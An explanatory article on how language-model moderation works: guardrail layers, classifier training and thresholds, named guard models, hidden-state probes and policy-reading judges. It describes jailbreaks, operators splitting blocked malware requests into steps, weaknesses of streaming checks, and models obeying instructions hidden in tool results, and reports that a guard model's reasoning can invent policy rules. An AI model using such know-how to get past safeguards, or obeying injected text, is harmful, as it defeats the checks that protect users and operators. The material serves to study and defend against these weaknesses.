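# Content moderation for large language models: how guardrails work, why they are bypassed and who sets the rules

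## What does it mean to moderate a language model?

A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to reply to whatever a person types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The same skill that lets a model explain chemistry to a pupil or draft a letter for a small firm can help someone poison or defraud others, so the companies that offer models moderate content by checking what users ask and what the models answer. A guardrail is any check around a model that blocks, changes or escalates a request or an answer. The moderation policy is the written rules that the guardrails enforce.

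The term comes from social media. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) defines content moderation there as deciding whether to publish, remove or flag what users post. A post on Facebook or X usually exists before anyone judges it. Other people see it, some of them report it, and the platform can remove it hours later or restore it if its author appeals. A chatbot generates an answer only when someone asks for it, and usually one person reads it in private. Because removing the answer later cannot change what that person has read, whoever wants to stop it has to act before the text appears or while the model is still writing.

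Moderation is also harder to notice in language models than on social media, according to the feature-by-feature comparison in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024). People can see when their post has been deleted, but a model that has learned to avoid a subject will usually still write something, often without giving a reason, and the user may never learn that a rule was applied.

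Privacy also limits the information a moderator has. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's generative-AI safety team, describes how a platform's misinformation classifier might make little use of a post's text and rely instead on how fast, and in what pattern, people reshared it. A private chat has no resharing, so a guardrail has to rely mostly on the words. Companies also show answers immediately, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that no human reviewer takes part at the moment of generation. Contract workers help train the automated systems beforehand, and see a great deal of disturbing material in the process.

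Moderating a language model differs from moderating a platform in degree. Platforms screen some posts before anyone sees them, and model providers review past conversations for abuse.

### One question on its way through the checks

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models discusses a user who asks which common household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Suppose the user types this into a chat assistant on the website of a shop that sells cleaning products. The shop pays a provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, to use its model rather than training one itself. It passes each customer's message to the model through an API, a connection between two programs. The shop is the app developer.

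Before the model reads the question, it reads the system prompt, which contains the shop's standing instructions. If these confine the assistant to orders and deliveries, the model will probably decline and suggest a better place to ask. If they tell it to give safety advice on everything the shop sells, it will probably answer. The model takes the text of the system prompt into account as it writes, but that text cannot block an answer.

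An input check is a separate program that can block a request before the main model replies. It is typically a guard model, a classifier trained to judge whether a request or an answer breaks a policy. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, filters around the Gemini models rate each prompt in four adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. The gas question would come under dangerous content. If the rating reaches the shop's chosen limit, the shop's software receives a block notice and the model writes nothing. A classifier can also trigger a milder response. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier suspects that someone is trying to produce spam or malware, the company can steer the reply by immediately adding instructions to Claude's system prompt.

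If the question passes the input check, the main model's refusal training influences its response, and declining is only one option. Anthropic thinks Claude should probably say which products to keep apart and why, because most people who ask are curious or careful and the information is easy to find. Claude should be more reluctant if someone demands step-by-step instructions for making the gas. OpenAI (2025) draws a similar line in its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave. A model should follow instructions except in certain categories, where it should refuse or give a "safe completion", an answer limited to what it can safely provide.

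Anthropic uses a thought experiment in which 1,000 different people send a model the same message. The model cannot tell them apart, so its answer works more as a policy for all of them than as a single choice. Some tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one person in a million would misuse the help. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking want to cause harm, because the harm they could do is small.

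A classifier then checks the model's answer, which may be more harmful than the question suggested. The provider has to choose between speed and caution. It can hold back the whole answer until the check is finished. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company does this for some users it suspects of violations, and they see no text if the answer fails the check. The provider can also show the words as they are generated and stop the model mid-answer, an approach Anthropic describes in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The former Meta employee says most teams show the response while the check is still running because they expect most responses to be harmless. They are probably right, but when a response is harmful, the user has already read part of it by the time it is stopped.

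Account review covers a user's activity across many exchanges. A long series of increasingly specific questions about cleaning products from one account is more significant than any one of them. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions, then searches the summaries for conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate. It can warn users or close their accounts. Before any ban, OpenAI can apply extra checks to everything an account sends, including requests on unrelated subjects. This can happen with some of its GPT-5.6 models when an account has recently sent many biological or cybersecurity requests that OpenAI's systems rate as potentially risky. OpenAI tells users that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean they have broken a rule.

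### Who controls which check

The provider controls refusal training and sets the limits that customers cannot change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's instructions outrank the app developer's, and the developer's outrank the user's. Developers and users may change the larger set of defaults, but not a small set of hard rules. Google's customers likewise cannot change some filters, such as the one for child sexual abuse material.

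The app developer writes the system prompt, chooses how to set the adjustable filters and decides who can use the app. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers make users log in, limit how much text they can enter, have a person review outputs where possible and give users a way to report problems. The cleaning shop could go further and let customers pick from a fixed list of questions. But a developer may do none of this, and Google's *Safety settings* lists the adjustable Gemini filters as off by default. A shop that changes nothing relies on the model's training and on the Google protections that developers can't change.

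Account review is hard to divide between the two companies, because the provider sees the shop's traffic but may not know which customer sent what. OpenAI asks developers to attach a scrambled identifier for each user. If one customer keeps asking about dangerous chemistry, OpenAI can then block that customer alone. OpenAI's guidance on cybersecurity requests warns that without the identifiers, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access. A blocked customer can open a new account with the shop, and only the shop can prevent that. Anthropic's *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API* calls safety "a shared responsibility" and the company's customers "a second line of defense".

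Most of this moderation disappears when someone downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, run and alter, and asks it the question at home. That person writes the system prompt or leaves it empty. No input or output check runs unless they install one, and there is no account for anyone to review. Refusal training remains in the model, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that basic techniques can remove it cheaply. The developer also cannot patch a copy it does not host.

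### Counting the mistakes

A classifier usually produces a score for how likely a text is to break the policy, rather than a yes or no. The threshold is the score at which the guardrail acts. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 1,000 requests reach a guardrail, 100 of them break the policy, and the operator tries two thresholds.

| | Low threshold (strict) | High threshold (lenient) |
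|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful requests let through | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 90 | 9 |
| Harmless requests let through | 810 | 891 |
| Recall | 90 of 100 = 90% | 60 of 100 = 60% |
| Precision | 90 of 180 = 50% | 60 of 69 = 87% |
| False-positive rate | 90 of 900 = 10% | 9 of 900 = 1% |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail catches. Precision is the share of blocked requests that were harmful, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks. Here, lowering the threshold catches 30 more harmful requests but also blocks 81 more harmless ones. Changing the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

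Any one of these figures can mislead badly on its own. A guard model with a low false-positive rate can look excellent even if it misses most harmful prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports tests of ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts. Three versions of Meta's LlamaGuard wrongly flagged only 1 to 3% of the harmless prompts, but they caught only 4.5 to 21.8% of the harmful ones. Most of the harmful prompts were deliberate attempts to get around safeguards, so recall on plainly worded requests may well be higher.

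Google's filters rate how likely a text is to be harmful separately from how severe the harm would be. An insult between friends may score high on probability and low on severity, while the gas question is closer to the reverse. If all of Anthropic's 1,000 imagined users type exactly the same sentence, and a classifier has nothing else to go on, every message gets the same score. No threshold can then separate the poisoner from the worried parent, so somebody has to decide what the rule should be.

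### Who is asking

A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests so that a model gives answers its safeguards should block. A strategy that works across most harmful requests in a domain is called a universal jailbreak. Some people attempt jailbreaks out of curiosity about the limits, and many others run into the limits without trying. *Moderation at the Crossroads*, a University of Chicago study of over a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in generative AI tools, found fiction writers complaining that filters had blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories. One user grew so wary of arbitrary warnings that they stopped using the tool.

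Fraudsters often make requests that look harmless individually. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia, partly by hand and partly with an automated chatbot. Other accounts in the same round of bans posed as law firms and as US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). A flirtatious message or a formal letter contains little for a content classifier to catch, so reviewing accounts probably matters more against fraudsters than checking single requests.

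State-backed operators openly ask chatbots for help with influence campaigns, but they also ask for help with ordinary office work. In a threat update covered by Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI said ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Accounts in another operation, described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), asked for social media posts and code to automate logins. All these cases come from OpenAI's own investigations, and it can report only the operators it caught.

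Violent extremists are a concern more because of how severe the harm could be than because of how many of them there are. Anthropic brings in outside specialists on terrorism and radicalisation to test its models with difficult prompts and look for gaps in its policies.

Moderation also has to serve people in distress, who are not adversaries. The UK AI Security Institute reports that over a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. Someone may ask about a toxic gas because they have just breathed it in, or because they are thinking of ending their life. Refusing to answer would fail someone who has been exposed, but a full answer could help a suicidal person end their life. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to point users to emergency services or give basic safety information whenever a life is at risk, regardless of the app developer's instructions. Anthropic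 also works with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should respond to people who may harm themselves.

### Why people call it an arms race

Attackers and providers learn from each other's actions. A refusal shows an attacker roughly what the model won't answer, and the attacker's next attempts give the provider new examples to train on. Social platforms saw the same pattern earlier. As their classifiers learned to recognise abusive words, abusers changed their spelling and code words, sometimes from week to week.

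Some operators have also worked around bans and blocks on language models. After their direct requests for malware failed, Russian-language operators asked for coding help in steps, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. A guardrail that checks each request separately is weak against this approach, which is one reason providers now look at accounts over time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that came back after an earlier disruption. Some operators also spread their work over several companies' models, so no single provider sees the whole operation.

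Guardrails have become harder to bypass in some areas. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well two leading systems, released six months apart, resisted requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system. The second took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The effort rose roughly fortyfold, but the comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the testers eventually bypassed the safeguards on both.

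## How do moderation classifiers work?

The checks on what goes into a chatbot and what comes out mostly depend on classifiers. To build one, a team decides what counts as harmful, collects and labels examples, and trains a model until its scores agree with the labels, rather than writing scoring rules by hand. Two early papers describe this process in unusual detail. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) explains how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service, and *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) introduces a guard model that Meta released for anyone to download. Newer guard models cover more languages, and some can judge an answer while the main model is still writing it, but developers build them in much the same way.

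### Categories, examples and labels

Building a moderation classifier starts with a hazard taxonomy, the list of harm categories that the classifier will recognise. OpenAI's list had five: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI graded the first three by severity. A call for violence against an ethnic group ranked as more severe than a derogatory stereotype. Mentioning the group neutrally or quoting hate speech in order to comment on it broke no rule. Markov and colleagues found that finer grades reduced disagreement among the people labelling examples.

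Llama Guard's six categories included weapons, illegal drugs and criminal planning, because people ask chatbots for a wider range of harmful things than they post on social media. Each category also needs guidelines that define what is allowed, and these can be strict. If a person expressed an intent to harm themselves, Inan and colleagues counted any reply without links to health resources as a violation, even if it was entirely supportive.

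Harmful messages are rare in real traffic, so examples are hard to find. Markov and colleagues saw self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, or about one in 2,500. To find more examples, they used a method called active learning. The current version of the classifier scored a large batch of traffic, and labellers then received a random selection, some messages with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40% of the messages chosen this way broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

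Labellers make mistakes, and their overall accuracy can hide the violations they miss. Over 96% of random traffic was harmless, so a labeller who marked everything harmless would agree with an auditor more than 96% of the time. OpenAI's auditors instead checked, in each category, ten messages that labellers had marked as violations and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. The team also split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and had it score the other half. Auditors checked a sample of the messages where model and label disagreed. If more than 30% of the labels in the sample were wrong, labellers relabelled all the disputed messages.

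OpenAI had GPT-3, an earlier language model, write training examples for the rarest categories. Made-up sentences also helped correct a bias in an early version of the classifier, which scored the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team added sentences that applied the same negative words to groups of people and to objects such as blankets. It labelled the sentences about people hateful and those about objects safe, so the classifier had to learn that neither the name of a group nor a negative word is hateful alone. But when the team added unchecked machine-written text, twice the size of the labelled set, the classifier got worse.

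Language models have since taken over much of the labelling too. Meta's in-house red team, specialists in attacking its systems, labelled the 13,997 pairs of prompts and answers behind the first Llama Guard. Only 89 of the prompts concerned self-harm. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models that the Chinese company Alibaba trained on 1.19 million examples. Several versions of Alibaba's Qwen models voted on the labels, with a small set of human labels as a reference.

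Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, were worried that general guard models may miss harmful requests that use technical language. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender or investor gives a risky asset, so a request for ways to hide one is a request for help with deception. The researchers had three models from different companies label questions about finance, medicine and law, and kept an example only if at least two chose exactly the same harm category. Labels from a model are cheap, but a guard model trained on them tends to repeat the labelling model's mistakes. The researchers used different companies' models to reduce that risk, which seems greater for Qwen3Guard, whose machine labels all came from one family of models.

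### How a language model becomes a classifier

OpenAI's classifier was a small GPT model in which eight small networks replaced the final layer that normally predicts the next word. Each network produced a separate score, one for each of the five categories and one for each of three especially severe subcategories. The design is fast, but the categories are fixed, and adding another requires more labelling and training.

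Llama Guard is a language model that gives its verdict as text. Its input contains an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, a numbered list of categories of unsafe content with descriptions, the conversation, and the required answer format. The answer must begin with "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", the codes of the violated categories follow.

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. When Llama Guard is about to write its verdict, software reads the probability of "unsafe" and uses it as the score. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.83, "safe" 0.16 and everything else 0.01, the score is 0.83. The software can act on that score without waiting for the category codes. To get a score for weapons alone, an operator puts only the weapons category in the list.

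The ordinary Llama 2 model that Meta started from could not do this, and it produced garbled answers when Inan and colleagues gave it the same kind of input. Training taught it the format and to stick to the list. In some training examples the team removed the category that a message violated and changed the label to "safe", so a question about explosives counted as safe when the list did not cover weapons. This made it possible to give Llama Guard a different policy without retraining it. Some later guard models rely entirely on this idea.

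A classifier's score depends partly on the mix of safe and unsafe examples in its training data, so a score of 0.83 does not necessarily mean that 83% of such messages are harmful. The Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in training made its model more permissive, so that it classified some borderline messages as safe instead of unsafe.

### Ten messages at two thresholds

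Somebody still has to choose the threshold, the score high enough to act on. Suppose the shop that sells cleaning products checks incoming messages for one category, help with poisoning, and blocks any message that scores at or above the threshold. The ten messages and their scores are invented.

| Message | Score | Harmful? | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when a parcel will arrive | 0.01 | No | Let through | Let through |
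| Asks which product removes limescale | 0.09 | No | Let through | Let through |
| Complains that a weedkiller killed the lawn | 0.22 | No | Let through | Let through |
| Asks why ammonia stings the eyes | 0.35 | No | Let through | Let through |
| Asks which products never to mix | 0.46 | No | Let through | **Blocked (error)** |
| Wants help with a crime story about a poisoner | 0.55 | No | Let through | **Blocked (error)** |
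| Asks for a poison in specialist jargon | 0.06 | Yes | **Let through (error)** | **Let through (error)** |
| Hints at making a neighbour's dog ill | 0.61 | Yes | **Let through (error)** | Blocked |
| Demands instructions for a toxic gas | 0.88 | Yes | Blocked | Blocked |
| Demands the same and names a victim | 0.94 | Yes | Blocked | Blocked |

At a threshold of 0.8, the guardrail makes two errors, letting through two of the four harmful messages. Recall is 50% and precision is 100%. At 0.4 it makes three errors, missing one harmful message and blocking two harmless ones. Recall rises to 75% and precision falls to 60%. The higher threshold produces fewer errors, but the shop should prefer the lower one if it thinks missing a poisoner is more than twice as bad as blocking a customer. To catch the message in jargon as well, the shop would have to lower the threshold to 0.06, and the guardrail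 would then block five of the six harmless messages.

Each category needs its own threshold, partly because some harms are worse than others and some are very rare. At OpenAI's figure of 0.04%, four prompts in 10,000 would involve self-harm. A classifier that caught all four but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 25 would be right. That may be acceptable if a flag only adds a helpline number to the answer, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts.

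### Finding the mistakes and training again

Before releasing a new version of its moderation classifier, OpenAI's staff looked for inputs that it misjudged. They found that a "#" was enough to produce a high hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets. Markov and colleagues also deleted words from training examples for as long as the score stayed at 0.8 or above. The average example shrank from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were in fact unsafe, but their short length suggests that a few words were often enough for a high score, regardless of context.

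The team corrected such faults with new synthetic examples and a different mix of training data. It also compared active learning with random selection as ways to choose new training messages. Starting from 6,000 labelled examples, it added about 2,000 messages from a pool of 500,000 in each of three rounds. The classifier improved more in every category when the messages were chosen by active learning.

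### Current guard models

Llama Guard 4, from 2025, works much like the first version but also accepts images, including several at a time. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the company made it by cutting down a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, to 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It can run on a single graphics processor. Thirteen of its 14 categories follow a list from the industry group MLCommons, and Meta added one for the abuse of tools that run code. The categories include defamation, false information about how to vote, and specialised medical or legal advice, which had no categories of their own in the two early lists.

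Llama Guard 4 handles text in the same languages as Llama Guard 3, which Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* lists as English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but its developers translated their training examples into only 15 additional languages. For most of the 119, it must rely heavily on what the underlying Qwen3 model had already learned. Size matters because a guard model has to run on every message. Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen Team reports that the smallest matches or beats some older guard models more than ten times its size.

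Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, groups IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's Nemotron guards with Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard as separate language models that learn moderation from large labelled datasets. Both the IBM and NVIDIA families also do more than catch harmful content. Granite Guardian can check whether a source document supports an answer. NVIDIA offers a Topic Guard alongside its Safety Guard, and the cleaning shop could use the Topic Guard to keep its assistant away from homework questions.

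Qwen3Guard differs most clearly in having a third label, "controversial", for messages that some policies would consider safe and others unsafe. To find such messages, the developers trained pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model in each pair was stricter, and marked the cases where the two disagreed. Qwen3Guard treats controversial messages as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

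The right mode depends heavily on whose policy applies. One comparison measured the 4-billion-parameter version by F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure out of 100. On Aegis, a test set with a strict policy, it scored 90.9 in strict mode and 75.3 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, which is more permissive, it scored 66.2 in strict mode and 80.9 in loose mode. An otherwise similar model with only two labels scored 86.1 on Aegis and 71.1 on ToxicChat, so the third label helped on both tests if the right mode was chosen. The Qwen Team's reported averages use the better mode for each test. This makes the model look better than it should, because an operator has to choose a mode before knowing the results.

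### Checking the question or the answer

A harmless request can get a harmful answer. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a sample answer that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The reverse happens when someone asks for something dangerous and the model declines. Inan and colleagues treated checking requests and checking answers as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it. One model can do both with a small change to its instructions.

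An input check has to predict whether the answer would be harmful, while an output check can examine the answer itself. When Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard check an answer, they also process the request that led to it, which makes them exchange classifiers in that role. Checking the output takes longer because the main model has to write something first.

The Qwen Team found that public test sets differ more on which requests are harmful than on which answers are. It suspects that some reflect a policy of allowing borderline requests and relying on the model to answer safely, while others reflect a policy of blocking any risky request. If so, a guard model can score lower on requests because it follows a different but reasonable policy. Meta recommends checking both requests and answers.

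### Whole answers or a running check

A guard model that waits for the complete answer has the most context, but it cannot interrupt the main model partway. Alibaba therefore offers a second version, Stream Qwen3Guard, which checks each token as the main model produces it. An ordinary guard model can imitate this by rereading the answer at intervals, but this takes more computation. If it rereads from the beginning after every 32 tokens, it processes 6,720 tokens over 20 checks of a 640-token answer, while the streaming version reads the 640 tokens once.

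To train a version of Qwen3Guard that checks answers token by token, the Qwen Team needed to know at which token each harmful answer became harmful, but its labels covered only whole answers. The team cut answers off after each token and had several language models finish them. If the ordinary Qwen3Guard classified at least 85% of the endings as unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate. Because language models can add harmful endings to harmless openings, another model then judged the cut-off text alone. The team labeled the first token that failed both tests as the point where the answer became harmful.

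The streaming version scores about two points lower than the ordinary one on average. In nearly 86% of 813 test answers, the first token it flagged fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first harmful one. The user may already have part of that sentence on screen. The classifier did worse when the text included the main model's informal reasoning before its answer, detecting the harmful content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

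A running check also has many chances to be wrong. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming systems, counts an answer as unsafe if the check triggers at any point. If a check had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm at each token, it would stop about 5% of harmless 500-token answers. Stream Qwen3Guard reduces the problem by requiring two suspicious tokens in a row.

### Reading a model's internal states

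A separate guard model delays each request, and changing its policy usually means gathering new examples and retraining it. Some researchers instead read a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes a text. Often they train a small classifier, called an activation probe, to recognise the patterns that harmful text produces in these states.

kNNGuard, a 2026 method, requires no training. An operator supplies 50 examples of allowed requests and 50 of forbidden ones, and the system stores the model's hidden states at the last token of each. When a new request arrives, the system compares it with the stored examples at nine layers of the model. At each layer, it finds the 13 closest examples and gives more weight to the closer ones. The layer's score is the forbidden examples' share of the total weight, and layers that separate the two groups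 more clearly count for more in the overall score. A small additional model that turns sentences into numbers according to their meaning provides a second score. kNNGuard uses the score with the higher confidence, or blends the two if their confidence is similar. The operator can change the policy by replacing the examples.

Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on longer inputs with two language models of about 4 billion parameters, and measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On harmful content, the hidden-state score reached an AUROC of 0.742 for inputs of up to 256 tokens but only 0.554 for inputs of more than 1,000.

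Hidden states shift as a text gets longer, so a long request no longer resembles the short stored examples. The last token's hidden state also summarizes thousands of tokens, which dilutes the effect of any harmful passage. The sentence model held up better because it reads only the first 256 tokens of each text, so it was still comparing short texts with short texts.

Two changes helped considerably, and neither required training. Ronchetti stored a second set of longer examples and used it for any input over 256 tokens, which raised the hidden-state score on the longest inputs from 0.554 to 0.722. Ronchetti then read the hidden states at every 256th token, instead of only at the last, and averaged the two highest scores, which raised the result to 0.828.

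These gains may not carry over to harder cases. In the long test prompts, the harmful subject ran throughout, and it could be detected about equally well from the beginning, middle or end. A single harmful request inside a long, otherwise harmless document would be harder to find. The closest test in the audit checked whether a given passage supported an answer, where one unsupported detail can make the whole answer count as unsupported. For inputs of more than 1,000 tokens, the best version of kNNGuard scored only 0.607.

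## How does moderation by written instructions work, and where is it weak?

Operators can write their rules in ordinary language and have a language model apply them, instead of training a classifier on labelled examples.

The shop that sells cleaning products could moderate by written instructions in three ways. It could write in its system prompt that the assistant must decline requests for poisons, and rely on the main model to obey. It could give the policy and a conversation to a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and ask whether anything in the conversation breaks it. Or it could use a guard model trained to apply whatever policy it receives.

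A system prompt is the cheapest option because it needs no second model, and it works fairly well for keeping a model on topic. *IH-Benchmark*, by three researchers at the security company HiddenLayer (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), tested whether 32 model configurations followed rules in a system prompt when user messages pushed against them. On average, the models kept to rules about permitted subjects and opinions in 93.8% of cases, but obeyed a ban on using any tools (outside programs that a model can call, such as a web search) in only 53.2%.

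A judge can check whether an answer obeyed the rules. *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), includes sample instructions for one. The judge receives the rules, the whole conversation and the latest answer, and rates from 1 to 5 how confident it is that the answer obeyed the rules. In the sample conversation, the operator has banned the word "pixel" and a user asks for a definition. The assistant explains what a "picture element" is, but later mentions "pixels per inch". A simple word search would find this slip, but a judge could miss it.

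Judges are more useful for rules that a word search can't express. The gaming platform Roblox compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of human experts in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o caught about 90% of the violations but also flagged about 9% of the harmless examples. That may be good enough for labelling training data, but the shop would annoy a lot of customers if it blocked every flagged message.

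### A guard model that reads the policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a policy and the content to judge, which can be a user's message, an answer or a whole chat. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes software that supplies the policy as the system prompt and asks the model to end with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

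The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tried different responses and was rewarded for reaching the same judgment as human experts when applying a policy.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the new models with Safety Reasoner, the ordinary gpt-oss models they came from, and gpt-5-thinking, a general model used as a judge. The first column shows results from an internal test in which several policies applied to each text. The other two show F1 scores on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data and on ToxicChat.

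| Model | Right on every policy | OpenAI 2022 data (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The internal test is hard because a text counts as wrong if the model misjudges any one policy. OpenAI does not say how many policies apply to each text, but if there were five and mistakes were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get only about 47% of the texts fully right. Training the 120b model to apply policies raised its score on this test by about 14 points. The gains were only a few points on the public tests, which are simpler, and gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than either safeguard model on ToxicChat.

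OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and may be the better choice for complex risks. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when a harm is new or changing, when there are too few examples to train on, or when a good explanation matters more than speed. Safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI reduces this by having small, fast classifiers choose what Safety Reasoner examines.

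The explanations can be wrong too. OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning may contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy. A developer who reads it to find out why the model blocked a message could fix the wrong sentence in the policy.

### Changing one sentence

Nandwana and colleagues point out that conversations about dating may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for children. Suppose a chat service for adults gives its guard model a policy that includes the sentence "Users may flirt and arrange to meet." If a user writes, "I like you. Coffee on Saturday?", the guard model should return "safe".

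The company then opens the service to 15-year-olds and changes the sentence to "Users may not flirt or arrange to meet." The guard model's parameters have not changed, but it should now mark the same message as a violation. A classifier that had learned the old rule from labelled examples would first need retraining.

In practice, a guard model may not apply an unfamiliar policy reliably. Roblox built Roblox Guard 1.0 to adapt to different policies, and published tests partly show how well it does so. Roblox's own rules have 25 categories, which include hate speech and terrorism but also matters that most public test sets leave out, such as asking for donations and directing users to other platforms.

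The team started with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters and trained it on 384,233 examples. Slightly more than half came from three public collections, which kept their own categories and definitions, so the training covered several policies. Language models generated the rest. One was given Roblox's policy and wrote requests designed to make a chatbot break it. Three others answered the requests, and further models judged the answers.

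For about two-thirds of the examples, another model wrote an explanation of how the policy led to the verdict. The team also varied the order of the explanation, verdict and category so that Roblox Guard would not depend on one format.

On Roblox's own test of 2,872 conversations, Roblox Guard had an F1 score of 79.6, compared with 66.3 for GPT-4o and 3.5 for Llama Guard 3. When Nandwana and colleagues trained a version without the machine-written examples, many of which came from Roblox's policy, its score fell to 20.3. The same change lowered its scores by at most about five points on several of the public tests, so having less training data probably explains only a small part of the drop. These results make it hard to accept their claim that Roblox Guard did so well on Roblox's test without task-specific tuning.

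Removing the written explanations lowered the score by about four points on two public tests but raised it to 82.3 on Roblox's own test. On OpenAI's 2022 data, Roblox Guard scored 70.3 and Llama Guard 3 scored 79.4. A guard model can be given any policy, but Roblox's results suggest that it applies a policy much better if it has trained on similar rules.

### Rules and messages in the same stream

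A language model reads its instructions and all other text as a single sequence of tokens. Markers show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, and the model has learned to treat the parts differently, but nothing outside the model forces it to. If the model opens a web page or an email for a user, that text joins the same sequence, and any instructions in it may influence the answer.

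McCauley and colleagues measured how models handle conflicting instructions. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. When text returned by a tool contained instructions that the user had not asked for, models resisted them 69.6% of the time. They passed more than 96% of similar tests without a conflict, so task difficulty does not explain most of the failures.

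Individual models varied widely around these averages. Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B-A22B resisted only 5.4% of the instructions hidden in tool results, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of them. Since all these models read a single stream, training must matter a great deal. However, the tests used prepared messages, and an attacker who could keep revising them might do better, even against the strongest models.

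*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined the same kind of conflict in eight models and found that some, including Llama-3.1-8B, usually followed the user over the system prompt. Researchers could tell from Llama's internal states which instruction it would follow. By altering those states, they raised the rate at which it followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. That experiment covered only four conflicts, and the study's rules concerned formatting and style, so models may treat safety rules differently.

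Guard models have the same weakness, because the text they judge arrives alongside the policy. OpenAI tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models as chatbots, a use it does not recommend, and found them often worse than the original gpt-oss models at following instructions. When the system prompt banned a phrase and a user tried to get the model to say it, the 20b version avoided saying it 64% of the time, compared with 79% for the original.

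OpenAI considers this less important in a guard model because users do not talk to it directly. But users write much of what it reads, and a message can include text meant to influence its verdict. OpenAI's test did not measure how often such text would change the verdict.

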